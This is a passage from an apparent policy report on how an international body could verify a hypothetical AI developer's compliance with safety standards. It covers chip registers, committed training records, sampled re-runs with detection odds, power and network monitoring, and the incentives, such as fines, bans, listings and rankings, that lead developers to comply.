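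| Outside sensors, plus re-running some of the work | That declared work happened and accounts for most of the chips' time | Meters in the data centre, detailed records and a secure place to re-run them | Important technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any breach that an employee knows about | Legal protection and private contact with staff | Available now, with uncertain results |
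| Staff interviews | Contradictions between the declaration and what staff know | Access to staff | Available now, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Hidden data centres, among other things | None from the developer, but a state must share its findings | In use now, but other states can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues are concerned with states that would go to great lengths to cheat. A body checking Developer A could accept weaker tools if the company's home state supports the inspection, because the company's chip supplier, electricity company and any cloud provider keep records that the company doesn't control.

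### Counting the chips

Developer A could start by giving the body a list of its data centres and the serial number of every AI chip in them. Inspectors would visit, choose some racks at random and compare the serial numbers with the list. Between visits, cameras and checks at the exits would show whether any chips had left. Scher and Thiergart estimate that counts like this could begin within a year, because they need no new technology. Developer A and its home state would have to let foreign inspectors into the buildings.

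The body could compare the list with sales records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. New chips are easier to follow than old ones because few companies can make them. Three firms produce the fast memory the chips need, and only ASML sells the most advanced machines for printing them.

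If Developer A rents its computers, the cloud provider can confirm how many it used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a comparison between cloud providers and banks, which financial regulators rely on to spot suspicious payments. The comparison fails for a company that owns its data centres, because its work doesn't pass through a provider.

Several servers around the world could also locate a chip by sending it a signal and timing the reply, which would show roughly how far away it was. This would save inspectors some travel, but a thief who extracted the chip's secret key could make another machine answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart thought the method would take two to four years to develop.

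### Records that Developer A can't rewrite

A count shows how much computing Developer A could do, but not what it did. Scher and Thiergart suggest that developers keep everything needed to repeat each training run, including the data, the settings and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

Computing and model records are among a developer's most valuable assets, so Developer A would keep them itself and give the body a cryptographic commitment to them. This is a digital fingerprint, like the one that identifies a model. Any later change to a record would show, but nobody can work out the record from its fingerprint. Software can combine thousands of fingerprints into one short code, so the body could store one code a day and Developer A could still prove later that a particular record was included.

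A digital signature adds proof of which system produced a record. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that runs a training job, takes fingerprints of the files involved and signs the result so that others can check it. The prototype handles fairly simple models that work with tables or images. A valid signature would show that nobody had altered the record, but it would not show that Developer A had sent all its training jobs through the system.

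Ideally, every AI chip would sign a record of its own work, so that Developer A couldn't leave anything out. This would require chips that won't start unless they are running approved software. Many current chips have some version of this feature, but Baker and colleagues doubt that it would withstand a determined attack. They cite 55 flaws disclosed in 2024 in related security technology from Intel and AMD. Some flaws in a chip's design are permanent, and replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

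### Re-running a sample

A commitment stops Developer A from changing a record but doesn't show that the record was true in the first place. To find out, the body can repeat some of the work. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientific claims about AI training, shows how this could work:

1. The developer divides the run into short segments and saves the weights at the start and end of each.
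2. It commits to these checkpoints.
3. A random draw then selects the segments to check. The random number doesn't exist until after the commitment, so the developer can't know which segments to prepare.
4. The checker loads the starting weights, repeats the training steps on the same data and compares its final weights with the developer's.

The two sets of weights will rarely match exactly. *OVIG* (2026), another proposal for checking training, explains that exact repetition is difficult in systems tuned for speed. *SciCheck* therefore measures the difference between the two results relative to how much the weights changed during the segment. The checker has to choose a tolerance wide enough to accept the variation in an honest record but narrow enough to reject a false one.

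Repeating work is expensive, so *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines occasional re-runs with quick measurements of how the model behaves. The paper tests this method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters (weights), and frontier models are probably hundreds of times larger. The method can also show whether a model was trained on particular data, so an international body could use it to check that Developer A hadn't trained its model on the 40 hacking tasks.

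### Has Developer A declared every large training run?

Suppose Developer A has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, a common type, which provide 438 million chip-hours a year. An H100 can do about 10^15 calculations a second, and we can assume training achieves 40% of that. A run of 10^25 calculations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, would take about 7 million chip-hours, or 1.6% of the year's total. A run of 10^26 calculations, California's threshold, would take about 16%.

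Developer A divides the year's work into a million records of 438 chip-hours each, covering its training runs, experiments and service to customers. It commits to all of them, and the body chooses some at random to re-run.

If a share f of the records is false, each check has a 1 − f chance of landing on a true one. The chance that all n checks land on true records is (1 − f)^n, so the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − f)^n. If 1% of the records are false, 100 checks have a 63% chance of catching at least one, and 300 have a 95% chance.

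| Share of records that are false | 100 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 63% | 95% |
| 1.6%, enough to cover a run of 10^25 calculations | 80% | 99% |
| 16%, enough to cover a run of 10^26 calculations | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The number of checks needed barely depends on the total number of records, as long as the body checks only a small fraction of them. Repeating the computing for 300 records would take about 131,000 chip-hours, or 0.03% of the year's computing, and cost about $400,000 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. Catching smaller violations takes many more checks. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that if 0.1% of records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one.

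These results depend most of all on the records being complete. If Developer A trained a secret model on chips missing from its records, every record could be true, and no number of checks on those records would reveal the model.

The formula also assumes that a re-run always exposes a false record. If it did so only half the time, 300 checks would have a 78% chance of success instead of 95%. Researchers have found ways to fake training records that could pass a simple re-run, and they have proposed extra defences. These include requiring a random order for the training data and checking whether each checkpoint shows signs of having memorised its most recent training data, as a real one should. Baker and colleagues warn that experiments on these defences are limited and that someone may find new ways around them.

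Random selection also has to weight each record by the amount of computing it covers. A record that covers a thousand times more computing than the others should be a thousand times more likely to be selected.

A mismatch doesn't prove that Developer A lied. If honest mistakes affected one record in a thousand, a check of 300 records would have a 26% chance of finding at least one. After a first mismatch, the body should ask for an explanation and draw more records.

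### Accounting for the rest of the time

The body can test whether the records are complete by adding up the chip time they cover and comparing it with the total the chips could have provided. Suppose the records account for 430 million of the 438 million chip-hours, including repairs and idle time. The missing 8 million would be enough for a hidden run of 10^25 calculations, so the body couldn't yet say that Developer A had declared every run of that size. It could rule out a hidden run of 10^26 calculations on those chips if the records were accurate.

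A developer could also hide computing work inside the time reported for a declared run. If Developer A reports that a run of 3 × 10^25 calculations took 30 million chip-hours, when the body would expect about 21 million, the other 9 million could conceal another large run. The excess could also have an innocent explanation, such as slow software or repeated calculations, which chips often perform to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give an example in which a run of 10^25 calculations makes the chips do 1.5 × 10^25.

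Baker and colleagues suggest that the checker assume the developer uses its chips efficiently, and offer technical help if the developer doesn't. They still expect this kind of accounting to have significant error bars. It is therefore better at ruling out very large secret runs than runs just over a legal threshold.

Power meters provide a separate check on the records. A chip's power use varies with its work, so the pattern can indicate whether it is training a model or running one for customers. These patterns are easy to fake if the inspector knows nothing else about the data centre. Scher and Thiergart proposed letting an inspector read the code briefly while measuring the chips doing approved work. After that, the inspector would need only the meters, unless the pattern changed. They thought this could be ready within two years.

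*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports an early step in this direction. Its measurements come from an NVIDIA H200 chip doing training, customer service and work unrelated to AI, and include training concealed within declared customer service. Developer A's data centres would be a much harder test because they have tens of thousands of chips and software that changes often.

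Another option is to limit what the chips can do. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange large amounts of data, whereas a small group can answer customers' questions alone. The body could ask Developer A to put the chips that serve its customers into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything outside. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart thought this was possible within a year using existing equipment. But the limits might interfere with services that handle images or video, and they would become less reliable if developers learned to train models over slower connections.

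Cankaya and colleagues propose monitoring the connection between the data centre and the outside world. A device would take fingerprints of all the data that enters or leaves and send only those fingerprints to the checker. The developer would get its own copy of what the device sends, so it could confirm that nothing else leaks out. Later, the checker would pick some fingerprints, and the developer would send the matching data to a secure facility, which would repeat the computation. The method can't directly detect a secret model that stays inside the building, but staff elsewhere would struggle to use such a model without creating traffic that the device records.

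*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, contains the strictest response to missing evidence. If inspectors couldn't be sure enough how a group of chips was being used, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. That might suit a treaty banning large training runs, but it would be too severe for Developer A's rule on cyber testing. The body could instead report how many chip-hours remained unexplained.

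### Keeping the developer's secrets

Re-running a record requires Developer A's data, code and weights, which the company won't send to an international body. One solution is a small, sealed data centre that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues suggest that the checker supply and guard the computers, so that Developer A can't tamper with the results. Developer A would control the area around them and inspect everything that leaves, so that the checker can't take the weights. The facility could receive terabytes of secret data and release only "match" or "no match" for each record.

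Both sides would still have to trust the equipment. The checker might worry about chips from Developer A's home country, and Developer A might worry about hidden transmitters. Scher and Thiergart consider mutually trusted computing hard to achieve between rival states. It should be easier to achieve between a company and a body that has no competing AI business, although the company's home state may also have concerns.

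Confidential computing aims to provide similar protection inside a chip. Both sides read a testing program in advance, then send encrypted data that only this program can open. The chip runs the program and signs the result. Developer A could submit its weights and the body could submit its secret hacking tasks, and neither would see the other's material. The signed result could include the model's fingerprint, which would help show that the tested version was the one on sale. UK AISI has tried such confidential evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy technology. The protection depends on the chip's security, so the weaknesses that affect signed records apply here too.

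In theory, Developer A could avoid re-runs altogether by proving mathematically that it trained the model correctly, without revealing anything else. But *OVIG* describes current proof systems as costly and difficult to use for routine training of large models.

Human inspectors also need rules about what they may see. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, sets such rules under the name "managed access". When inspectors arrive at a sensitive site to investigate a suspected breach, the host can remove confidential papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit chemical tests to checking whether a banned substance is present, and let inspectors choose some buildings at random instead of entering them all. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns about anything it withholds.

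Developer A could do much the same in its data centres. Staff would turn off the screens and cover any unreleased hardware, and inspectors would choose five of 20 halls and count the chips there. If the company refused to open one hall, it could instead offer electricity records and let the inspectors check the hall's exits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites chemical inspections as a precedent but warns that such comparisons have significant limits. A chemical sample can reveal a banned substance, but a chip looks the same whether it is training a secret model or serving customers. Managed access would therefore help inspectors count chips, but the body would still need records and sensors to learn how Developer A used them.

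States also have little experience of managed access in real disputes. In the convention's first 25 years, no state requested a challenge inspection, which lets one state demand a check of a suspicious site in another. Inspectors have mostly practised these visits in exercises.

### Hidden sites and smaller runs

All this accounting starts from the data centres the body knows about. Epoch AI searched for large facilities and located only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It traced many more to an owner, but hundreds of thousands or even millions had no known owner. A more thorough search would find more.

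Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power around 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. On the assumptions used for Developer A, a site with 10,000 chips could finish a run of 10^25 calculations in about a month. A run of 10^26 would take more than nine months, giving employees, suppliers and intelligence agencies more time to notice it.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites would be the first part of a verification system to fail as AI needs less computing. Developers keep getting the same ability from fewer calculations, so a fixed computing threshold gradually covers fewer of the dangerous models. Lowering the threshold would cover many more sites and companies, most of them harmless. They also compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that these focused more on controlling known chips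 than on finding hidden ones.

Small training runs are hard to detect even in declared data centres. Suppose Developer A secretly gives a declared model extra training in hacking, using 10^23 calculations. This would take about 69,000 chip-hours, or 0.016% of the year's total. The body would need about 19,000 checks to have a 95% chance of catching a false record. The body would probably do better to test the models in use and talk to the engineers.

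Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models, so that governments understand new abilities and can prepare defences before those abilities spread. They don't expect it to keep any particular ability out of reach forever.

### Costs and time to readiness

Scher and Thiergart made the estimates below in November 2024. Assuming strong political support for international cooperation, they rated the feasibility of most of these methods as high, but rated re-running and secure processors as medium.

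| Method | What it proves | Cooperation it needs | Estimated time to readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and counts | Declared chips are where the developer says they are | Lists and site visits | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of entrances and exits | Chips don't leave unnoticed | Permanent equipment on site | Under 2 years |
| Remote location checks | A chip's rough location | Online chips with secure keys | 2–4 years |
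| Register of training runs | Nothing by itself, but it gives checkers something to test | Detailed, confidential records | Under 1 year |
| Re-running a sample | Declared work happened as described | Code, data and weights in a trusted facility | 1–5 years |
| Limits on connections | Groups of chips can't easily join a large training run | Changes to network equipment, plus inspections | Under 1 year |
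| Power and network signatures | Chips are still doing approved work | Brief access to code, then continuous measurements | Under 2 years |
| Secure processors beside the chips | What each chip is doing | Physical access to the chips, or new hardware | 2–5 years |

Two years later, much of the technical work is still prototypes and designs. Cankaya and colleagues published a specification for their network device, and expect a demonstration version to cost only about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. A version that both a developer and a suspicious government trusted would need far more testing.

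Secure processors would be a bigger project. Scher and Thiergart thought the simplest kind might take one or two years to develop and another year to manufacture and fit to existing chips. Baker and colleagues found that grants for one family of these devices totaled $4.1 million in 2024, with another $2–10 million expected for related hardware.

The body could ask Developer A to start with chip counts and commitments to its training records. Baker and colleagues point out that developers could securely store their work for analysis once the methods improve. If Developer A committed to its 2027 records as it created them, a checker could test them with better tools in 2030, and expecting that check might discourage the company from cheating in 2027. Developer A would have to keep the underlying data until then, because a fingerprint can't replace a deleted record.

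## Why developers comply, compared with states and funders

Nearly every check described so far depends on Developer A doing something it could refuse, such as keeping a log, opening a data hall or sending a copy of a report. International bodies have decades of experience getting states to do such things, and some experience with funders, meaning aid agencies and foundations that report what they give. Developers share some incentives with both groups, but a developer also has competitors who gain whenever it waits.

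| | States | Funders | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they gain from a shared standard | Other states accept the same limits | A good name, and data on what other donors are doing | Rivals bear the same costs, and customers and governments trust the product more |
| What disclosure costs them | Military secrets and some freedom of action | Staff time, embarrassment over failed projects, sometimes danger to local partners | Trade secrets, evidence for lawsuits, later releases |
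| Who can punish them | Other states, and sometimes banks and investors | Parliaments, boards and peers, but rarely with a fine | Regulators, courts, customers, investors and staff |
| Whether they can leave | Usually, after giving notice | Yes, by no longer publishing | They can leave a voluntary scheme at once, but escape a law only by leaving the market or the country |

### Why states break treaties

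*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that states usually intend to keep the treaties they sign. Governments spend years negotiating a treaty, so the result tends to reflect what they want. Once the treaty is in force, officials follow it out of routine, and anyone who wants to break it has to persuade colleagues. Chayes and Chayes offer this view as a useful assumption and accept that nobody can prove it with statistics.

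In their view, most breaches happen because the treaty's wording is unclear, the state lacks the capacity to comply, or the required changes take time. Capacity is often a problem when a treaty aims to change private behaviour. A government that promises to cut sulphur dioxide by 30% has to pass a law, write regulations and make power stations and drivers obey them. Similarly, Developer A's home state could sign a treaty on cyber testing in good faith but have nobody who can read the test logs.

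If this is right, clearer rules, expert help and money will often do more good than punishment. But Developer A has plenty of money and some of the best engineers in the world, so of these causes, unclear wording is the most likely to apply to it.

Chayes and Chayes give an example from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence. A treaty banned tests of "components" of such a system. A legal unit in the Defense Department reviewed each test against detailed internal rules and concluded that the devices weren't capable enough to count as components. The rules were secret, and outsiders couldn't necessarily observe the features that made a device legal. Developer A's lawyers could interpret "autonomous hacking" in a similarly narrow way, perhaps by deciding that a model that received one hint from an engineer wasn't autonomous, and they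 might sincerely believe it. An international body could prevent much of this by publishing its own interpretations and requiring developers to submit theirs.

These three causes don't explain every breach. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol set clear limits on air pollution and gave governments about ten years to meet them, but several governments, some of them rich, missed their targets.

### Treaties that ask for little

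Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agree that states comply with most treaties, but think this may be because most treaties require little of them. They imagine a school board member who concludes that rehearsals are useless because her district cut them by 75% and its orchestras still make no more mistakes at concerts than another district's. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music. States can likewise choose easy treaties, so a low number of breaches doesn't show that they would comply with a difficult one.

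Downs and colleagues define the depth of a treaty as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries each charge tariffs of 100%. Both gain if they both cut tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other keeps its word. The only deterrent is that the other country will raise its own tariffs again for some time. With a cut of 5%, two periods of retaliation are enough to make cheating unprofitable. As the cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, and even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the pattern would apply to many agreements between competitors.

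World trade rules fit this pattern. Before 1995, a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling. Under the World Trade Organization, a ruling takes effect unless every member rejects it, a change that accompanied more demanding rules. Some breaches also look deliberate. Under a 1920s naval treaty limiting the size of warships, Japan built a cruiser 20% larger than it had announced, which is hard to blame on ambiguity or a lack of capacity.

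The evidence is mixed. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that some arms treaties of the late 1980s and early 1990s made deep cuts with little enforcement, though they suspect the Soviet Union's collapse explains much of this. They also argue that companies made most of their early cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals before the Montreal Protocol was ratified. But governments later made the protocol much stricter and used both approaches to support it, creating a fund to help poorer countries comply and restricting trade with countries that stayed out.

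A rule that only requires AI developers to run a hacking test would probably have excellent compliance, because the leading developers already run such tests. Compliance would be harder if Developer A's model scored 23% a week before launch and the outside firm needed another month to test the safeguards. An international body should therefore record how often its standard leads developers to delay a release or add a safeguard, as well as how many developers comply.

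Even perfect compliance can leave the problem unsolved. Chayes and Chayes mention that members of the whaling convention stayed within their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

### How banks enforce a list of countries

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes standards for fighting money laundering and terrorist financing. It can't fine a country that ignores them, but since 2010 it has regularly published lists of countries with weak controls. Most of these countries are on the "grey list" of those that have promised to fix the problems.

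In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) finds that the listings led international banks to move resources away from the named countries and significantly increased the number of states that criminalized terrorist financing. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, Morse said that about 20 countries had strong laws against it in 2009 and more than 100 did about six years later.

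She said the pressure starts with FATF assessors, who grade a country against the standards. A country with enough failing grades becomes eligible for listing. Once it is listed, foreign banks check payments to and from it more closely, which makes those payments slower and more expensive. The country's own banks start to lose business and lobby their government for stricter laws, which banks rarely do. In the Philippines, the companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad joined the lobbying.

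Researchers disagree about how much damage a listing does. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, estimate that grey-listing cuts the money flowing into a country by 1.3–2.6% of its quarterly GDP, and that the country recovers only 40–70% of the loss after it leaves the list. They also review several studies that found little or no effect, and explain that the effect is hard to measure because banks may react before the formal listing. Banks also have other information, including many competing lists and commercial risk profiles of individual clients. Even if the true loss is small, the threat of listing could still work, because a finance minister who expects a large loss will act before learning its actual size.

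An international body could publish a similar list of developers that fail or refuse audits, but it would need others to act on the list, as banks do on the FATF's. According to a Lawfare review of Morse's book, the FATF cannot itself sanction commercial activity and relies on private companies. Those companies respond partly because their regulators punish carelessness about risky clients. Morse put the fines for such failures at close to $2 billion in 2021. A hospital that buys software from a listed AI developer would face no comparable penalty. Governments could give the list more force by requiring banks, hospitals and power companies to justify using a listed developer's models.

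Frontier developers also often have more bargaining power than listed countries. Lagarda and Verastegui find that the loss of inflows is concentrated in emerging and developing economies. The Basel Institute on Governance (2025) acknowledges that low-income countries are over-represented on the grey list, although the FATF added Bulgaria, Croatia and Monaco in 2023 and 2024. Most listed countries need foreign banks more than the banks need them. Customers, however, often depend on a frontier developer more than it depends on them, because a company that has built its products around the developer's model may need months to switch. A list would therefore work best against a developer whose customers have a good alternative.

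Lagarda and Verastegui also caution that their results don't show any reduction in money laundering. A country can pass a good law to get off the list and then hardly enforce it, and a developer could likewise adopt a safety framework and hardly follow it.

### How a ranking influenced aid donors

Publish What You Fund, a small British non-profit, scores donors on how much they disclose about their aid, and donors face no fine for a low score. *The promise* (Weaver, 2020) reports that the group's 2020 Aid Transparency Index covered 47 donors and 35 indicators, and that collecting and checking the data takes hundreds of hours each year.

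Honig and Weaver (*A Race to the Top?*, 2019) compared donors' transparency before and after they joined the Aid Transparency Index and interviewed people who work in aid. They found that the index changed what some donors published, mainly through officials inside the agencies. These officials cared about their professional standing, learned from the indicators what good disclosure looked like, and didn't want to rank below their peers. Weaver's summary for the non-profit Publish What You Fund, *Does the Aid Transparency Index work?*, attributes the index's authority to its independence and to donors and outside reviewers helping to check the ratings.

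According to an erratum to the study, agencies responded very differently. China's Ministry of Commerce came last in both 2013 and 2014, which suggests that a ranking has little effect on an organisation that doesn't care what the other members think of it.

Staff at frontier developers might respond like the aid officials. A safety manager at Developer A could show her boss a poor grade from an outside index and ask for two more engineers. She would also know which missing document had lowered the score. This could improve the company's reports cheaply.

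Rankings are more promising as a way to get better information from developers than as a way to make them act on it, for example by changing a release. An aid agency that publishes its spending does not lose recipients to a rival, but a developer's safety manager who asks for a month's delay has to persuade people who expect to lose customers.

### A fine against a month's delay

Suppose Developer A has an annual turnover of $20 billion, spread evenly over the year, and earns a fifth of it in the EU. It can either wait a month for the safeguard test or release the model now and hide the result. If it hides the result, it has a 20% chance of being caught and fined 3% of its turnover, the maximum under the EU's AI Act. All figures except the 3% are illustrative.

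| Quantity | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fine of 3% | $600 million |
| Expected fine at a 20% chance of detection | $120 million |
| Expected fine at an 80% chance of detection | $480 million |
| One month's sales | About $1.7 billion |
| Six months' sales in the EU | $2 billion |
| Expected loss of EU sales at a 20% chance of a six-month ban | $400 million |

On these figures alone, Developer A appears better off cheating, because $1.7 billion is about 14 times the expected fine. Even if the fine were certain, it would cost only a little over a third of a month's sales.

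That comparison exaggerates the cost of waiting. Developer A would keep selling its older models during the delay, many customers would wait for the new one, and the lost profit would be smaller than the lost sales. If the delay cost the company about 7% of the month's sales, the loss would roughly equal the expected fine. But a rival that launched during that month might win customers and keep them for years. The comparison also leaves out lawsuits, legal fees, damage to the company's reputation and the harm the model might do to other people. The actual fine could also be well below the maximum.

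An international body can raise the chance of detecting a breach even if it has no power to punish. Comparing logs, re-checking audits and protecting whistleblowers might raise that chance from 20% to 80%, which would quadruple the expected fine. Downs and colleagues caution that discovery deters cheating mainly because of the reaction it provokes. If no regulator acted on the breaches the body found, the expected fine would still be zero.

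### Losing a market

A ban can cost far more than a fine because the losses continue until the company complies. It can also take effect without waiting for years of appeals, and rivals can sign up the company's customers during the ban. In the example, a six-month ban from the EU would cost Developer A $2 billion in sales, more than three times the maximum fine. The loss would be smaller if the ban covered only the new model and customers went back to an older one.

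In a small example from Italy, the data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The company restored the service about four weeks later, after it had explained more clearly how it used personal data, given people a way to object and added an age check. The authority didn't impose its €15 million fine until December 2024, and OpenAI appealed. The ban had produced changes long before then, but they were fairly cheap to make, and a demand to delay a major model would meet more resistance.

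A ban also creates problems for the government that imposes it, because local businesses lose a useful tool and may complain loudly. A developer can exploit this by threatening to leave before it is banned. In May 2023, Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. The EU is too valuable a market for most developers to abandon. A country with 0.2% of Developer A's sales has almost no leverage alone, but 50 such countries acting together would account for 10% of sales.

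### Secrets and lawsuits

Developers have a good reason to withhold a full record of a training run as a trade secret, because the record could save a rival months of experiments. The date of a test or the number of attempts is much less sensitive, so developers have fewer good reasons to refuse a body that asks for those facts first.

Developers also worry that their test results could be used against them in lawsuits. If a criminal uses Developer A's model to attack a hospital, the hospital's lawyers will ask for the test results, and a log of 92 successful attacks would help them show that the company knew about the danger. The company's own lawyers may therefore discourage optional tests or advise staff not to write much down. A compulsory test changes this advice, because having no log would then look worse than having one that shows successful attacks. Courts may also treat compliance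 with a recognised standard as evidence of reasonable care, so the records could help Developer A defend itself.

Liability is a weaker deterrent for the worst disasters. If a company's assets and insurance total $50 billion, it loses no more from causing $500 billion of damage than from causing $50 billion. This is one reason to require safeguards in advance instead of relying on courts afterwards.

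### Customers, investors and staff

Large customers can make an audit a condition of buying. American software companies routinely pay for independent reports on their security controls, known as SOC 2 reports, largely because business customers ask for them. But these customers mainly want to protect their own data, so a bank has less reason to ask whether an AI model could help someone attack a hospital. Governments have a broader interest, so they are the customers most likely to demand evidence about dangers to other people.

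Investors can lose a great deal if a company cheats on a test. In September 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The company's shares fell by about a third within days, and the scandal eventually cost it more than €30 billion. Volkswagen had sold the cars since 2008, however, so the risk of such losses hadn't prevented the fraud. Investors in Developer A would also profit from an early release, and few of them could tell a careful hacking test from a careless one.

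Developers depend heavily on a small number of skilled staff, who can easily find other jobs. In 2018, after thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, Google said it wouldn't renew it. But staff pressure doesn't always favour caution. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed, and he was back within days. Many of these employees stood to gain from a planned sale of shares. Employees who own part of the company have a financial reason to oppose delaying a launch, even if they are worried about the model.

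### Competition law and the home state

Developers might find it easier to delay releases if they all did so together, but an agreement between competitors to do this could break competition law. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust fumes. An agreement to improve safety would be easier to defend than that one, but agreeing on release dates would still be risky because customers would have fewer products to choose from.

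A government that dislikes a standard can also use competition law against it. In 2019, the US Justice Department investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to meet stricter emissions limits than the federal government wanted. It closed the investigation a few months later without taking action. Developers would face less legal risk if governments set the standard and each company accepted it separately. They could also reduce the risk by sending their test results to the international body instead of to each other.

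The home state also influences Developer A through government contracts, export licences and permits for data centres. These kinds of ties gave OpenAI and Anthropic strong reasons to agree when the White House asked them to withhold models from British testers. An international body cannot offer or threaten anything comparable, so Developer A is unlikely to defy its home state to please one.

### Self-regulation without sanctions

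In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In 1989, the American chemical companies' trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members were required to follow codes on pollution, safety and relations with local communities, but faced no serious penalty if they didn't.

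*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) uses toxic emissions data from 1987 to 1996 to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. Without outside checks, a poor performer could join to improve its reputation and change very little.

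The study measured emissions but not accidents, which Responsible Care also aimed to prevent. Companies also chose whether to join, so the slower improvement may have had other causes. The study still gives an international body good reason not to treat membership as evidence of safety. The chemical association itself began to require independent certification in the 2000s.

American nuclear power companies did better after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when they set up an institute that inspects every plant, grades it and shows the results to the chief executives of the other companies. A bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums, and a federal regulator can shut the plant down. The institute keeps its reports confidential, so managers can be fairly open with the inspectors. Frontier developers also share the damage when one of them causes a disaster, but they have no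 system in which rivals inspect each other and a regulator can close the worst performer.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

In 2023, Anthropic promised in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies heavily on published safety plans and risk reports.

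Chayes and Chayes might see this as an adjustment to changed circumstances. Anthropic made the change openly, and a promise that would put a careful company out of the race might not make the world safer. Downs and colleagues would probably see a deep promise with no enforcement, which lasted until keeping it looked likely to be expensive. Both explanations fit the facts, and in either case no outsider could hold Anthropic to its original pledge. The similar promise in the Seoul Commitments, which Anthropic has also signed, doesn't change this, because each company sets its own thresholds.

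The change also suggests that a developer may be more willing to report its risks than to stop work because of them. One case can't establish this for the whole industry, but it fits developers' incentives, since they could lose customers by pausing work, while a report takes some staff time.

A shared standard could reduce the disadvantage of pausing by binding competitors too. The Montreal Protocol dealt with a similar problem by taking effect only after at least 11 states, representing two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the chemicals, had joined. Governments could write a pause rule that takes effect once it covers, say, the developers of eight of the ten most capable models. Developer A could then accept the rule without fear of stopping alone. A higher threshold would reassure it more, but would also make it easier for a few developers, or one powerful home state, to block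 the rule.

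## Choosing an institution and acting on a breach

A pause rule, like any shared standard, needs a body to run it. Outside the EU, no international body can make a frontier developer open its records, and none has a procedure for dealing with one that breaks a standard.

### Four candidates

Governments could give the OECD or the International Network a permanent technical secretariat that follows up on developers' reports. They could create a body that audits how well each state regulates AI and certifies those that pass. They could set up an inspectorate whose own staff enter companies and data centres. Or the United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, could make an arrangement between themselves.

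| | Access to developers | Technical skill | Coverage of the US and China | Speed | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger OECD or Network secretariat | Voluntary, or through members' institutes | Good in the Network, limited at the OECD | The US belongs to both, China to neither | Months | Moderate, because members pay for it and may block findings |
| Body that certifies states | Through the home state's regulator | Needs people who can judge a regulator's work | Both would have to join or accept trade losses | Several years | Fairly good if staff decide, weaker if members vote |
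| Inspectorate | Direct, if a treaty allows it | Needs a large expert staff of its own | Both would have to admit inspectors | Probably four years or more | Good on paper, but home states can obstruct visits |
| US–China arrangement | Through each government | High | Complete | Weeks for a hotline, years for inspections | Weak, because each government backs its own companies |

The estimates of speed are based on older organisations. President Eisenhower proposed what became the IAEA, the UN's nuclear watchdog, in December 1953, and its statute took effect in July 1957. The Chemical Weapons Convention took a decade to negotiate, then more than four years to take effect after it was signed. Expanding an existing body can be much quicker. In April 2009, seven months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, G20 leaders turned a small forum of financial officials into the Financial Stability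 Board and gave it a broader mandate.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that continued, a model that only a few companies could afford when negotiations began would cost a hundredth as much four years later, when inspectors started work.

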